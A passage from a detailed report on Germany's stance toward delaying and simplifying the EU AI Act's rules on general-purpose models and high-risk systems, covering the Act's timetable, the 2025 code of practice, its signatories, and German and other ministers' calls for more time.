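# Germany's stance on delaying and simplifying the EU AI Act's general-purpose model rules, 2024 to 2025

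## The two sets of rules at issue and their timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over the following years. Before most of them applied, German governments and the heads of German companies pressed the EU for more time and lighter duties. In 2026 the EU postponed part of the law.

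The dispute concerned two sets of rules in the Act, which public debate about "delay" often conflated. One governs general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The other governs high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or in regulated products such as medical devices. In the best-known appeal from industry, in July 2025, company leaders asked for a pause of both sets of rules. The federal government is on record as seeking a delay to the high-risk rules. For general-purpose models, it reportedly asked instead to change which ones count as posing "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties.

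### General-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, according to Leuven law professor Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The resulting chapter applies to the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and can generate language, according to a Commission statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

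Article 53 sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including recognising when rights holders have reserved their works. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

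Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group when its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
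- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most German companies encounter these rules as customers. A machine builder that puts a purchased model into its product does not become the model's provider by doing so. It receives the documentation that Article 53 requires the provider to supply. One stated purpose of that documentation is to let such firms comply with their own duties under the Act. Pausing the general-purpose rules would therefore have spared model developers some work but left industrial users without information they might need to comply with the high-risk rules.

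### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that filters job applications and software that sets prices for life or health insurance.

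Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system falls under the high-risk rules if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. Section A covers much of what German manufacturers make, including machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B covers cars, aircraft and railways. The Act applies to these indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules under each sector's own law.

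The duties for high-risk systems are those of product safety law. Before selling a system, the provider must set up a risk-management process and use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The system must log its operation automatically and come with usable instructions. People must be able to oversee and stop it, and its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be appropriate to its purpose. The provider also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment and the CE mark, and for most Annex III uses it must register the system in an EU database. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use the system.

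National authorities supervise compliance with the high-risk rules, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. The German government therefore has an administrative stake in the high-risk rules that it lacks in the general-purpose rules.

### Why standards matter to the argument for delay

Many of the high-risk requirements set goals without figures. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but does not specify that level for a given product. Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, provide the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard's reference, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity").

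A company can comply without standards, but it must then devise and justify its own method, and it may lose the right to assess itself. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system must use an outside certifier, a "notified body", if neither harmonised standards nor equivalent Commission specifications exist. Some product laws in Annex I let a manufacturer skip outside certification if it has applied all the relevant standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or specifications covering the AI requirements. Providers in the other seven areas of Annex III assess themselves whether or not standards exist. The lack of standards therefore burdened some makers of regulated products more than a firm selling recruitment software, though neither had a recognised method to follow.

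The standards were late, and in early June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, as Isabelle Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Commission's November proposal to amend the Act, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), named missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the problems that threatened to raise compliance costs considerably. As an alternative to delay, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" when the standards organisations miss their deadline, with the same presumption of conformity for companies that follow them.

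The lack of harmonised standards is a weaker argument for delaying the rules on general-purpose models, because Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The code is a voluntary document setting out how providers can meet their duties. Those that decline to sign it can show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. In 2025 the main issue for providers of general-purpose models was whether the code would be ready in time.

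### The original calendar

The pre-publication text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) set the timetable in months from entry into force: six for the bans on certain practices, twelve for the rules on general-purpose models, twenty-four for most other rules and thirty-six for the rules on AI in regulated products. Articles 111 and 113 of the published Act turned these into calendar dates. The last two columns of the table give calculated dates, showing when each deadline would have fallen if a pause had delayed them all by the same amount.

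| Rules | Original date | With a one-year pause | With a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: duties for newly marketed models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose models: Commission's enforcement powers, including fines | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models: compliance deadline for models marketed before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2029 |
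| High-risk systems: sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems: regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2029 |

Article 113 brings the chapter on general-purpose models forward to August 2025, but it exempts the article on fines from that earlier start and does not mention the European Commission's investigative powers. Both therefore follow the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, in the version it published before the 2026 amendments, also gives that date for the start of enforcement.

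From August 2025, a developer with a new model had to comply with the duties, but the Commission could not fine it for a breach until August 2026. A one-year pause of the duties alone, with the enforcement date unchanged, would have lifted them only for the year when breaches could not be fined. Developers whose models were already on the market had until August 2027 to comply anyway.

The high-risk rules also have a transitional provision, which is more generous. Under Article 111, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If a postponement also moves that cut-off date, companies get more time to prepare, and the systems they sell in the extra months can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

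The EU eventually postponed both start dates for the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the European Commission's updated timeline, it kept August 2025 as the start date for the general-purpose model duties and August 2026 for their enforcement.

### How the EU can stop the clock

A date in an EU regulation is binding until another law changes it. Neither a member state nor the European Commission acting alone can suspend it. The EU adopted the Act through the ordinary legislative procedure, so any amendment must go through the same procedure, as the Commission noted in its 2025 proposal.

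Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, only the Commission may propose such a law, though governments and the European Parliament can ask it to. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then amend the text and must both approve the same version. The Council decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany is the largest member, with a little under a fifth of that population. It cannot pass a postponement by itself, nor can it block one alone, because a blocking minority needs at least four states.

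A "stop the clock" law postpones duties that have been adopted but do not yet apply. The EU passed one in spring 2025, when Parliament and the Council deferred companies' sustainability-reporting duties within seven weeks of the Commission's proposal. Delaying the AI Act's duties took longer. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, followed by the Council on 29 June, according to the final text (European Union, 2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk duties for Annex III would have begun to apply.

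By this reckoning, the general-purpose rules were much harder to delay. An appeal in July 2025 left the institutions about a month to propose and pass a law before the duties began. After 2 August 2025, the EU would have had to suspend duties that already applied to new models.

Changing which models count as posing systemic risk is legally easier than changing a date. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the computing threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

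### Who decides Germany's position

The Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), a new ministry under Karsten Wildberger, has led Germany's work on the Act since May 2025. The economy and justice ministries led jointly under the previous government and still have a say. The economy ministry usually conveys industry's concerns, while the justice ministry is responsible for consumer protection and has an interest in fundamental rights. The Chancellery settles disputes between ministries, and Friedrich Merz, chancellor since May 2025, speaks for Germany when EU leaders meet. When the ministries cannot agree, Germany usually abstains in the Council, which under qualified majority voting has the effect of a vote against.

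The Bundesrat, the chamber of the sixteen state governments, has no vote in the Council, but the constitution gives it the right to help form Germany's position on EU matters. The federal government must take its opinions into account and give them more weight where the states' own powers are at stake.

Germany also had to appoint its own supervisors for the high-risk rules. The deadline for member states was 2 August 2025, but four months later the German bill to make the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the central market surveillance authority was still a draft, as the law firm CMS reported in *AI Act* (2025). Germany thus contributed to one of the delays that the Commission cited as grounds for postponement.

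In November 2023, before the Act was adopted, Olaf Scholz's government joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called, and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. Negotiators still agreed on binding rules that December. Germany hesitated for some weeks, then voted for the compromise text in February 2024, as did every other member state. The Council formally adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, according to European Sources Online.

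## The code of practice for general-purpose models, 2024 to August 2025

The AI Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms and leaves much of the practical detail to the code of practice. Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply. It arrived ten weeks late, and the delay became an argument for postponing the duties. German industry associations publicly criticised the drafts, but neither German government of the period is on record with a comparable verdict.

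### Drafting and delay

The AI Office ran the process but left the writing to independent experts. On 30 July 2024 it invited interested parties to take part, and the European Commission reported that a public consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The office then appointed the experts to chair four working groups, and the Commission credited 13 of them with the final text. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, one group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and reducing it through a company's internal governance.

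About 1,000 participants commented on the drafts, including model providers, small firms, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The chairs and vice-chairs decided what went into the text. Providers, who would have to follow the code, also had their own workshops.

The experts released a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December. The first drew 354 survey responses and the second 336, according to the chairs' statement in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025, according to the law firm Heuking's *The practical guide to general-purpose AI models* (2025), but did not appear until 11 March. The chairs then wrote that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. The Commission missed the May deadline and published the final version on 10 July. This left providers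 23 days, instead of three months, to study it before their duties began.

Disagreement over the code's content caused part of the delay. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) wrote in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the first three drafts failed to satisfy the participants. Rights holders wanted strict technical rules on the use of their works in training, while model providers wanted to choose their own methods. The politics had also changed since the Act's adoption. By April 2025 the Commission was promising to cut red tape for business, so the experts were adding detail to a law while the EU was starting to simplify its rules.

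The Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected to the third draft on 31 March. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it said the draft imposed demanding and costly reporting burdens, especially on industrial uses of AI, and gave too little guidance on complying with the Act. The code addresses companies that develop models, and most BDI members buy them, but in March it was still unclear when a firm that adapts a purchased model becomes a provider itself. In guidelines of 18 July, the Commission gave a rule of thumb that a firm becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it, an amount few manufacturers come near.

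In April, an article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a Berlin-based forum on constitutional law, argued that the draft added requirements that the Act does not contain, and that a small group was effectively regulating general-purpose models without legal rules of procedure or oversight by member states. However, the chairs met member state representatives in the AI Board, where national governments advise on the Act's application, and the European Commission counted such representatives among the participants in the drafting. Governments could therefore comment on the drafts, but they had no vote on the wording.

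The digital industry association Bitkom (2025) criticized the final version more mildly. It found the text simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the law. Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management board, still called for much less paperwork and for changes to the testing duties, which the association considered extensive but vague.

### What the three chapters ask of a signatory

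The final code contains twelve commitments, divided into 40 measures. Its first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. It contains 32 of the 40 measures, so only eight apply to other providers.

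The transparency chapter centres on a standard Model Documentation Form, where signatories record details such as the model's properties, its intended uses, how it was trained and how much computing power that took. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. A German software firm that integrates a language model therefore knows what information to expect from its supplier.

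Under the copyright chapter, a signatory commits to:

- draw up a copyright policy, keep it current and apply it;
- collect only material to which it has lawful access when it crawls the web;
- identify and respect the reservations by which rights holders exclude their works from such use;
- reduce the risk that the model produces infringing output, and prohibit infringing uses in its terms;
- name a contact for rights holders and handle their complaints.

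The third of these caused the most argument. It requires signatories to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website operator does not want automated programs to visit, and to respect other appropriate machine-readable signals. Rights holders object that the file was never designed for copyright and gives them too few options. But Marcelin and Apraxine point out that rights holders have not agreed on a replacement.

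The safety and security chapter requires a written framework explaining how the provider will assess systemic risks and at what point it will act on them. Every signatory must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must submit a report on each model before placing it on the market and keep the report up to date, as the law firm Jones Day (2025) explained. It must also protect the model against theft and unauthorised release throughout its life. The chapter also provides for evaluations by outside experts, with some exceptions.

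### What signing brings

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The code gives signatories only limited protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) stressed that it is not a "safe harbour", because a signatory must also carry out its commitments. The code also does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

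Without the code, each provider would have had to interpret its duties alone. A large developer with a legal department can do that, but the code saves a small one considerable work, so it is odd to complain that the code is bureaucratic.

When the code appeared, the Commission had not yet published its accompanying guidelines on which models count as general-purpose or its template for the public summary of training content. Both followed later in July. Companies' complaints of too little time to prepare were therefore reasonable as far as these documents were concerned, although the duties themselves had been in the Official Journal for a year.

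### The Scholz government: light implementation, no word on the code

In November 2023 Olaf Scholz's government wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. The code of practice resembles what the government wanted in form, since experts drafted it in consultation with industry and signing it is voluntary. But it is backed by binding duties that the government had opposed.

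After the Act's adoption, the government publicly emphasised light implementation. On 1 August 2024, the day the law entered into force, the economy ministry said the priority was now efficient, innovation-friendly implementation with little bureaucracy, clear rules and no double burdens (*BMWK*, 2024, reposted by the industry network Silicon Saxony). The ministry also listed the Act's deadlines, including the twelve-month deadline for general-purpose models, without objecting to any of them.

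Volker Wissing, the digital minister, was more openly critical. After the Act entered into force, he told the German news agency dpa that he would have liked a more innovation-friendly law, but that "a compromise is better than no regulation at all". He said that start-ups did not want to hire lawyers and that developers would avoid Europe if they could never be sure they were legally safe. Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*, which carried the interview in English, also reports his call for lean supervision that builds on existing authorities. Wissing's ministry did not lead on the Act, though he represented Germany's agreed position in the Council.

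The government set out its view more formally in September 2024, in reply to 30 questions from the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU). It wanted an efficient structure that was friendly to business and innovation and used scarce resources sensibly, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024). It planned to bring an implementing law to cabinet in the first quarter of 2025. Ministries were still discussing almost everything else.

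These three statements are about how Germany would organise its own supervision, which mainly concerns the high-risk rules. None of them mentions the code of practice or contains a request for a later start date. The CDU/CSU asked which German authorities would be responsible and whether companies would have a single point of contact, but it did not ask about the code.

No public assessment of any of the drafts by Wissing or the Scholz government is known. The timing may partly explain this. The coalition broke up on 6 November 2024, eight days before the first draft appeared. Scholz lost a confidence vote in the Bundestag three days before the second, and Germany elected a new parliament on 23 February 2025, a little over two weeks before the third. Wissing stayed in office throughout and also took over the justice ministry, one of the two lead ministries, but the government had no majority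 and, after the election, was on its way out. German officials may well have commented on the drafts in Brussels, but if they did, the government did not make their comments a public position.

### The Merz government and the AI Board

Friedrich Merz became chancellor on 6 May 2025, four days after the deadline for the code. His government is also not known to have taken a public position on the code before its publication. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, Karsten Wildberger, the new digital minister, said in June that Germany would be open to longer deadlines because technical standards were delayed. That reason, however, applies to the high-risk rules.

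The new government made its clearest statement on general-purpose models on 21 July, eleven days after the code's publication. The far-right AfD had asked about AI systems that act autonomously or alter their own code, and whether the government was considering new laws or a moratorium on developing them. Wildberger's ministry replied for the government that requirements on transparency, copyright and, for some models, risk management would apply to providers from 2 August. The AI Office would supervise providers directly, and Germany planned no national rules for models on top of the EU's, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025).

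The ministry cited the code once, noting that it provides for external evaluations of models with systemic risk. It did not say whether the code was good or too burdensome. Replies of this kind describe existing law, so the lack of criticism does not prove that ministers were content. Still, twelve days before the duties began, the responsible ministry presented the date as settled and expressed no wish to move it.

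Germany, like every member state, also had one representative on the AI Board. The Board met on 24 March 2025, while comments on the third draft were still open, and again on 30 June, ten days before the code was published. Under Article 56, the Board and the AI Office had to assess whether the code covered the Act's duties for model providers. On 1 August the Commission and the Board confirmed that the code was an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission lists no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October, so the members presumably gave their assessment in writing.

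The Board's published joint assessment shows that the governments collectively accepted the code, but not how Germany or any other state judged it. No German dissent is on record. The governments could still have a say if the Commission uses an implementing act to make the code generally valid across the EU, because a committee of national experts could reject such an act by qualified majority.

### Who signed and who refused

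On 1 August 2025 the Commission named the first 26 signatories. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was once the best-known hope for a German large language model. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the company told the AI Office it would sign the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. Aleph Alpha had moved away from developing frontier models and towards AI services for businesses, including adapting other developers' models. It therefore had little reason to take on duties meant for the most capable models.

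A second German company, Black Forest Labs from Freiburg, which develops image-generating models, is also on the Commission's list. Large industrial groups such as Siemens and SAP are not. The code is not meant for firms that only use general-purpose models, so their absence is not in itself a sign of protest.

The European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names in April 2026. A later version had 21, after eight had dropped off and one had joined. The two German companies and the large American signatories remained.

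Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path with AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

### The duties begin on 2 August 2025

Calls for a pause had grown over the summer. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, told the Commission on 5 June that August was too early because the code and other guidance were still missing. Company leaders made the same argument in their appeals a few weeks later.

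The Commission answered in July that the Act's legal deadlines would stand. It was willing to discuss only the date the code itself would take effect, and suggested the end of 2025, according to Marcelin and Apraxine. That would have given signatories more time to put the code's measures into practice without changing when the law's duties began.

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as legislators had decided in 2024. For the first year, however, the Commission could not fine providers or formally investigate them.

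In a note of 31 July, Taylor Wessing (2025) described the result as a transition period in practice, though not in law, in which supervisors were to act proportionately. The AI Office had to rely on cooperation, and the code gave it a framework for working with the companies that had signed.

Providers still had to comply during the year without fines. If a developer released a model in October 2025 without proper documentation and had not fixed this by August 2026, the model would still be in breach and the Commission could then act. The grace period most helped companies that needed a few more months to finish their paperwork, which was the problem the code's late arrival had caused.

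From August 2025, German companies buying new models had a right to information about them, but for the first year no authority could force suppliers to hand over the documents. A company that needed them sooner had to secure them by contract.

The enforcement date also stayed the same. On 31 July 2026, Bitkom reminded its members in *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026) that from Sunday, 2 August, the Commission and the competent authorities could check compliance and punish breaches.

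## The Merz government's first calls for more time, May and June 2025

The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD took office on 6 May 2025. Its written position on the AI Act did not request a delay, but three weeks later its digital minister was calling for more time for companies. In June he gave the reason that technical standards were late, an argument that concerns high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

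### The coalition agreement

The SPD's *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025), the agreement the governing parties negotiated that spring, covers the Act in a few sentences. The parties pledged to work for lower burdens on business while the Act's technical and legal details were being worked out ("im Zuge der technischen und rechtlichen Spezifizierungen"). They promised national implementation that was "innovationsfreundlich und bürokratiearm" (friendly to innovation and light on bureaucracy), a central service point for companies, and market surveillance that was not split among many authorities. They also said they would adapt the EU's digital laws to the pace of development, though a German government can only press for that in Brussels.

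"Technical and legal specifications" can cover the standards and guidelines for high-risk systems as well as the code of practice, whose third draft was only a few weeks old. The parties named none of these. They wanted to influence detail that others had yet to write, which does not require moving a date. Elsewhere in the same chapter they promised to take an active part in standardisation bodies, where experts were working out most of the high-risk detail.

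*Digital Policy Highlights of the German Coalition Agreement 2025*, an English summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the burdens as being "removed". The German verb, *abbauen*, is usually closer to "reduce" in this context.

### Wildberger in Berlin and Luxembourg

Before Karsten Wildberger joined the debate, MLex, a regulatory news service, had reported that the European Commission was considering pausing the AI Act's rollout and amending the law. German founders reacted with some sympathy, according to Sifted's *EU could pause AI Act rollout amid industry backlash* (2025). Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha welcomed any effort to cut bureaucracy. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI Association who runs an AI testing company, pointed out that central compliance tools, especially technical standards, were not ready. Rasmus Rothe of the investor Merantix Capital liked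 the signal but expected founders to lose time and money because of the uncertainty.

Bavaria's digital minister went further than anyone in Berlin by calling for a moratorium on the Act in May 2025. He later claimed to have been the first in Germany to do so publicly, according to the Bavarian state government. He recalled that the idea had seemed hopeless at the time and that people had at best smiled at it.

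Wildberger appeared at re:publica, a conference on digital society held in Berlin from 26 to 28 May. On 27 May the news service Table.Briefings reported that he was calling for more time for companies to implement the Act and considered some of its provisions already outdated. He also told Table.Briefings that Germany would take "a lean approach" to its national implementing law and bring it to cabinet as soon as possible.

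On 6 June he met the other telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg. He said there that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", according to Table.Briefings. His reason was that the technical standards were late, so companies lacked something they needed in order to comply.

In this guarded sentence, Wildberger said he was open to reviewing an extension but did not ask for one. He gave no length and did not say which deadlines he meant. He also left out the complaint about outdated provisions, which would have implied changing the Act's content as well as its deadlines. He may have had no agreed position to present, since a minister in the Council speaks for the whole government and the economy and justice ministries still had a say on the Act. The federal government did not formally ask for a one-year delay of the high-risk rules until October.

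### The other governments at the table

The ministers had no proposal to vote on. Simplification of digital law was one of fifteen items under "any other business", and they took note of a report by the Polish presidency, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025). Andrews, writing for the IAPP, dated the discussion to 5 June, but the minutes show that day was for transport.

Poland had put the idea of stopping the clock to ministers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, reported it as a Polish proposal to delay the Act and other digital laws where standards were missing. The presidency's own paper, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), attributed the idea to stakeholders and offered it only "for further analysis". The presidency had consulted widely,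 but the thirteen organisations it named as participants in its April roundtable were all business associations or alliances. In the public session, however, Poland's state secretary Dariusz Standerski promoted the mechanism himself for certain parts of the Act, as Agence Europe reported in *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

A few days later, Standerski explained his conditions, saying that the issue was not "freezing the enforcement" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). He wanted the compliance tools, meaning standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice for general-purpose models, to exist before the matching duties began. If the code was not ready, he said, pausing the general-purpose rules should be an option.

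He saw a problem with the timing, because those rules would apply from August and the Commission did not plan to propose legislation until the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the rules. It is hard to see how this would have helped, because the Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and leniency towards governments would not have relieved them of their duties.

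The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, asked for two more years. The two press accounts differ on what he wanted to postpone. Andrews reports that it was every part of the Act not yet in place, which in June 2025 would have included the general-purpose duties due in August, while heise online reports that it was only some of those parts. Unlike Wildberger, he specified how long the delay should last. Neglect at home does not explain the Czech request, since the country was further along than Germany with its national implementation.

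Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, made the broadest demands. She wanted a general moratorium on new digital rules and a reform of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to remove obstacles to AI development. Neither demand was a request to postpone the AI Act. By October, when Denmark held the Council presidency, she was defending a pause for the same reason as Germany, that the standards for high-risk systems were late, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

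Spain was sceptical of a delay. Its minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but not deregulation, and said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them.

Germany was more open to a delay than Spain, but it asked for less than the Czech Republic and Denmark did, and it was vaguer than Poland about its conditions. The Commission's answer resembled the German wording. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, but she made no commitment. Bertuzzi reported that talks inside the Commission on a possible delay had so far covered only the high-risk requirements.

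Wildberger's reason for seeking more time concerned only the missing standards. Heise online's English report made this less clear by also mentioning the missing code and describing the models the code covers as "application-specific", the opposite of general-purpose.

### How far the missing standards carry the argument

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, to write standards on ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment. These subjects match the duties of high-risk providers almost one for one. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, but when the ministers met five weeks later, companies still had no harmonised standard under the Act.

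The timetable caused part of the delay. The Commission made its request a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the experts began work on a text that legislators were still changing. They also had to find consensus among national delegations on subjects with little settled practice. Kai Zenner, head of office to the German Christian Democrat MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines left companies and regulators too little time to deal with technical standards for such a fast-changing technology. Germany had voted for those deadlines in 2024. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also found slow progress on technical guidelines and on interpretations that apply across sectors.

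Late standards justify a later deadline only if companies cannot reasonably meet the existing one. In June 2025 the duties for sensitive uses under Annex III were almost fourteen months away, and those for regulated products under Annex I almost twenty-six, so Wildberger's argument rested on a forecast. The forecast was sound, because companies need time to apply a standard after it is published. A manufacturer has to adapt its development process, retest the product and write new documentation, and for some products it then has to wait for an outside certifier. Standards that arrived in mid-2026 would therefore have been too late for the August 2026 deadline.

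The law lets a company use its own method instead of the standards, so calling them an essential condition for compliance is an overstatement. Using its own method costs a company more and gives a less certain result, which is harder for a medium-sized supplier to bear than for a large group. These difficulties are a good reason for more time, but they do not show that compliance was impossible.

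The lateness of the standards also did not settle how long a delay should last or point to the Czech figure of two years in particular. A government that wanted standards first could tie the new date to their publication or pick a fixed date. According to Standerski, critics of a conditional date feared that the rules would never apply, while critics of a fixed extension of, say, six months expected to be in the same position when it ran out. Bertuzzi noted that because industry helps to write the standards, a postponement could give companies an incentive to slow that work down.

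The argument also does not apply to every high-risk duty. For the fundamental rights impact assessment, the Act provides for a questionnaire template from the AI Office, not a harmonised standard. A late standard on robustness therefore does not justify delaying that duty, although a late template might.

As stated, the argument about missing standards does not hold for general-purpose models, because their providers can rely on the code of practice instead. But the code was also overdue on 6 June, and Standerski made a parallel argument on that basis. There is no record of Wildberger making it. The parallel argument lost most of its force once the code appeared in July, whereas the high-risk standards were still missing at the end of the year.

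### Does talk of delay discourage compliance?

Virkkunen raised this objection in Luxembourg, saying that the discussion had already created uncertainty and that companies had become less willing to engage with the process. She offered no figures, but the effect is plausible, because if the deadline moves, a firm that spent money on compliance in 2025 loses part of its advantage over a competitor that waited. Marianne Tordeux-Bitker of the lobby group France Digitale made the same point more angrily, telling Sifted that businesses had spent over a year building the rules into their work and that reopening them was "completely contemptuous".

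In *Don't abandon our values*, Zenner and Hallensleben argued against a long suspension. Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that was writing the AI standards, so he knew well how late they were. He and Zenner argued that a significant delay would prolong legal uncertainty for European AI firms and confirm the EU's reputation for drafting laws well but enforcing them poorly. They also warned against giving way to Washington, which had reportedly asked Brussels to stop enforcement. Instead, they wanted a support package for small firms and stronger central enforcement.

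Yet they conceded the point that mattered most to Wildberger, writing that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk obligations "might even be imperative". Zenner had gone further in Sifted, where he was sympathetic to adding a year but called reopening the whole debate "really toxic" for smaller companies. Berlin and these critics therefore disagreed less about whether the high-risk rules needed more time than about what else might change once the law was reopened.

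Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, thought a pause could help regulators as well as companies, provided that companies kept working towards compliance. He told Andrews that European data protection authorities had tolerated a period of adjustment after two court rulings upset the rules on international data transfers.

The objection applies most strongly to open-ended talk of delay. A quick postponement to a known date does some harm to those who prepared early, but afterwards everyone can plan. Wildberger's demand was modest, but it didn't help compliance departments much, because he suggested that the deadline might move without saying when or by how much. Companies were then left uncertain for over a year, because the amending law did not appear until July 2026.

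### Germany's own late law

In Luxembourg, Wildberger spoke about standards, which Germany could not deliver alone. Each member state had to appoint its own supervisors, and Germany was late with that too. The deadline for naming at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, the body that approves outside certifiers, was 2 August 2025, and many states missed it.

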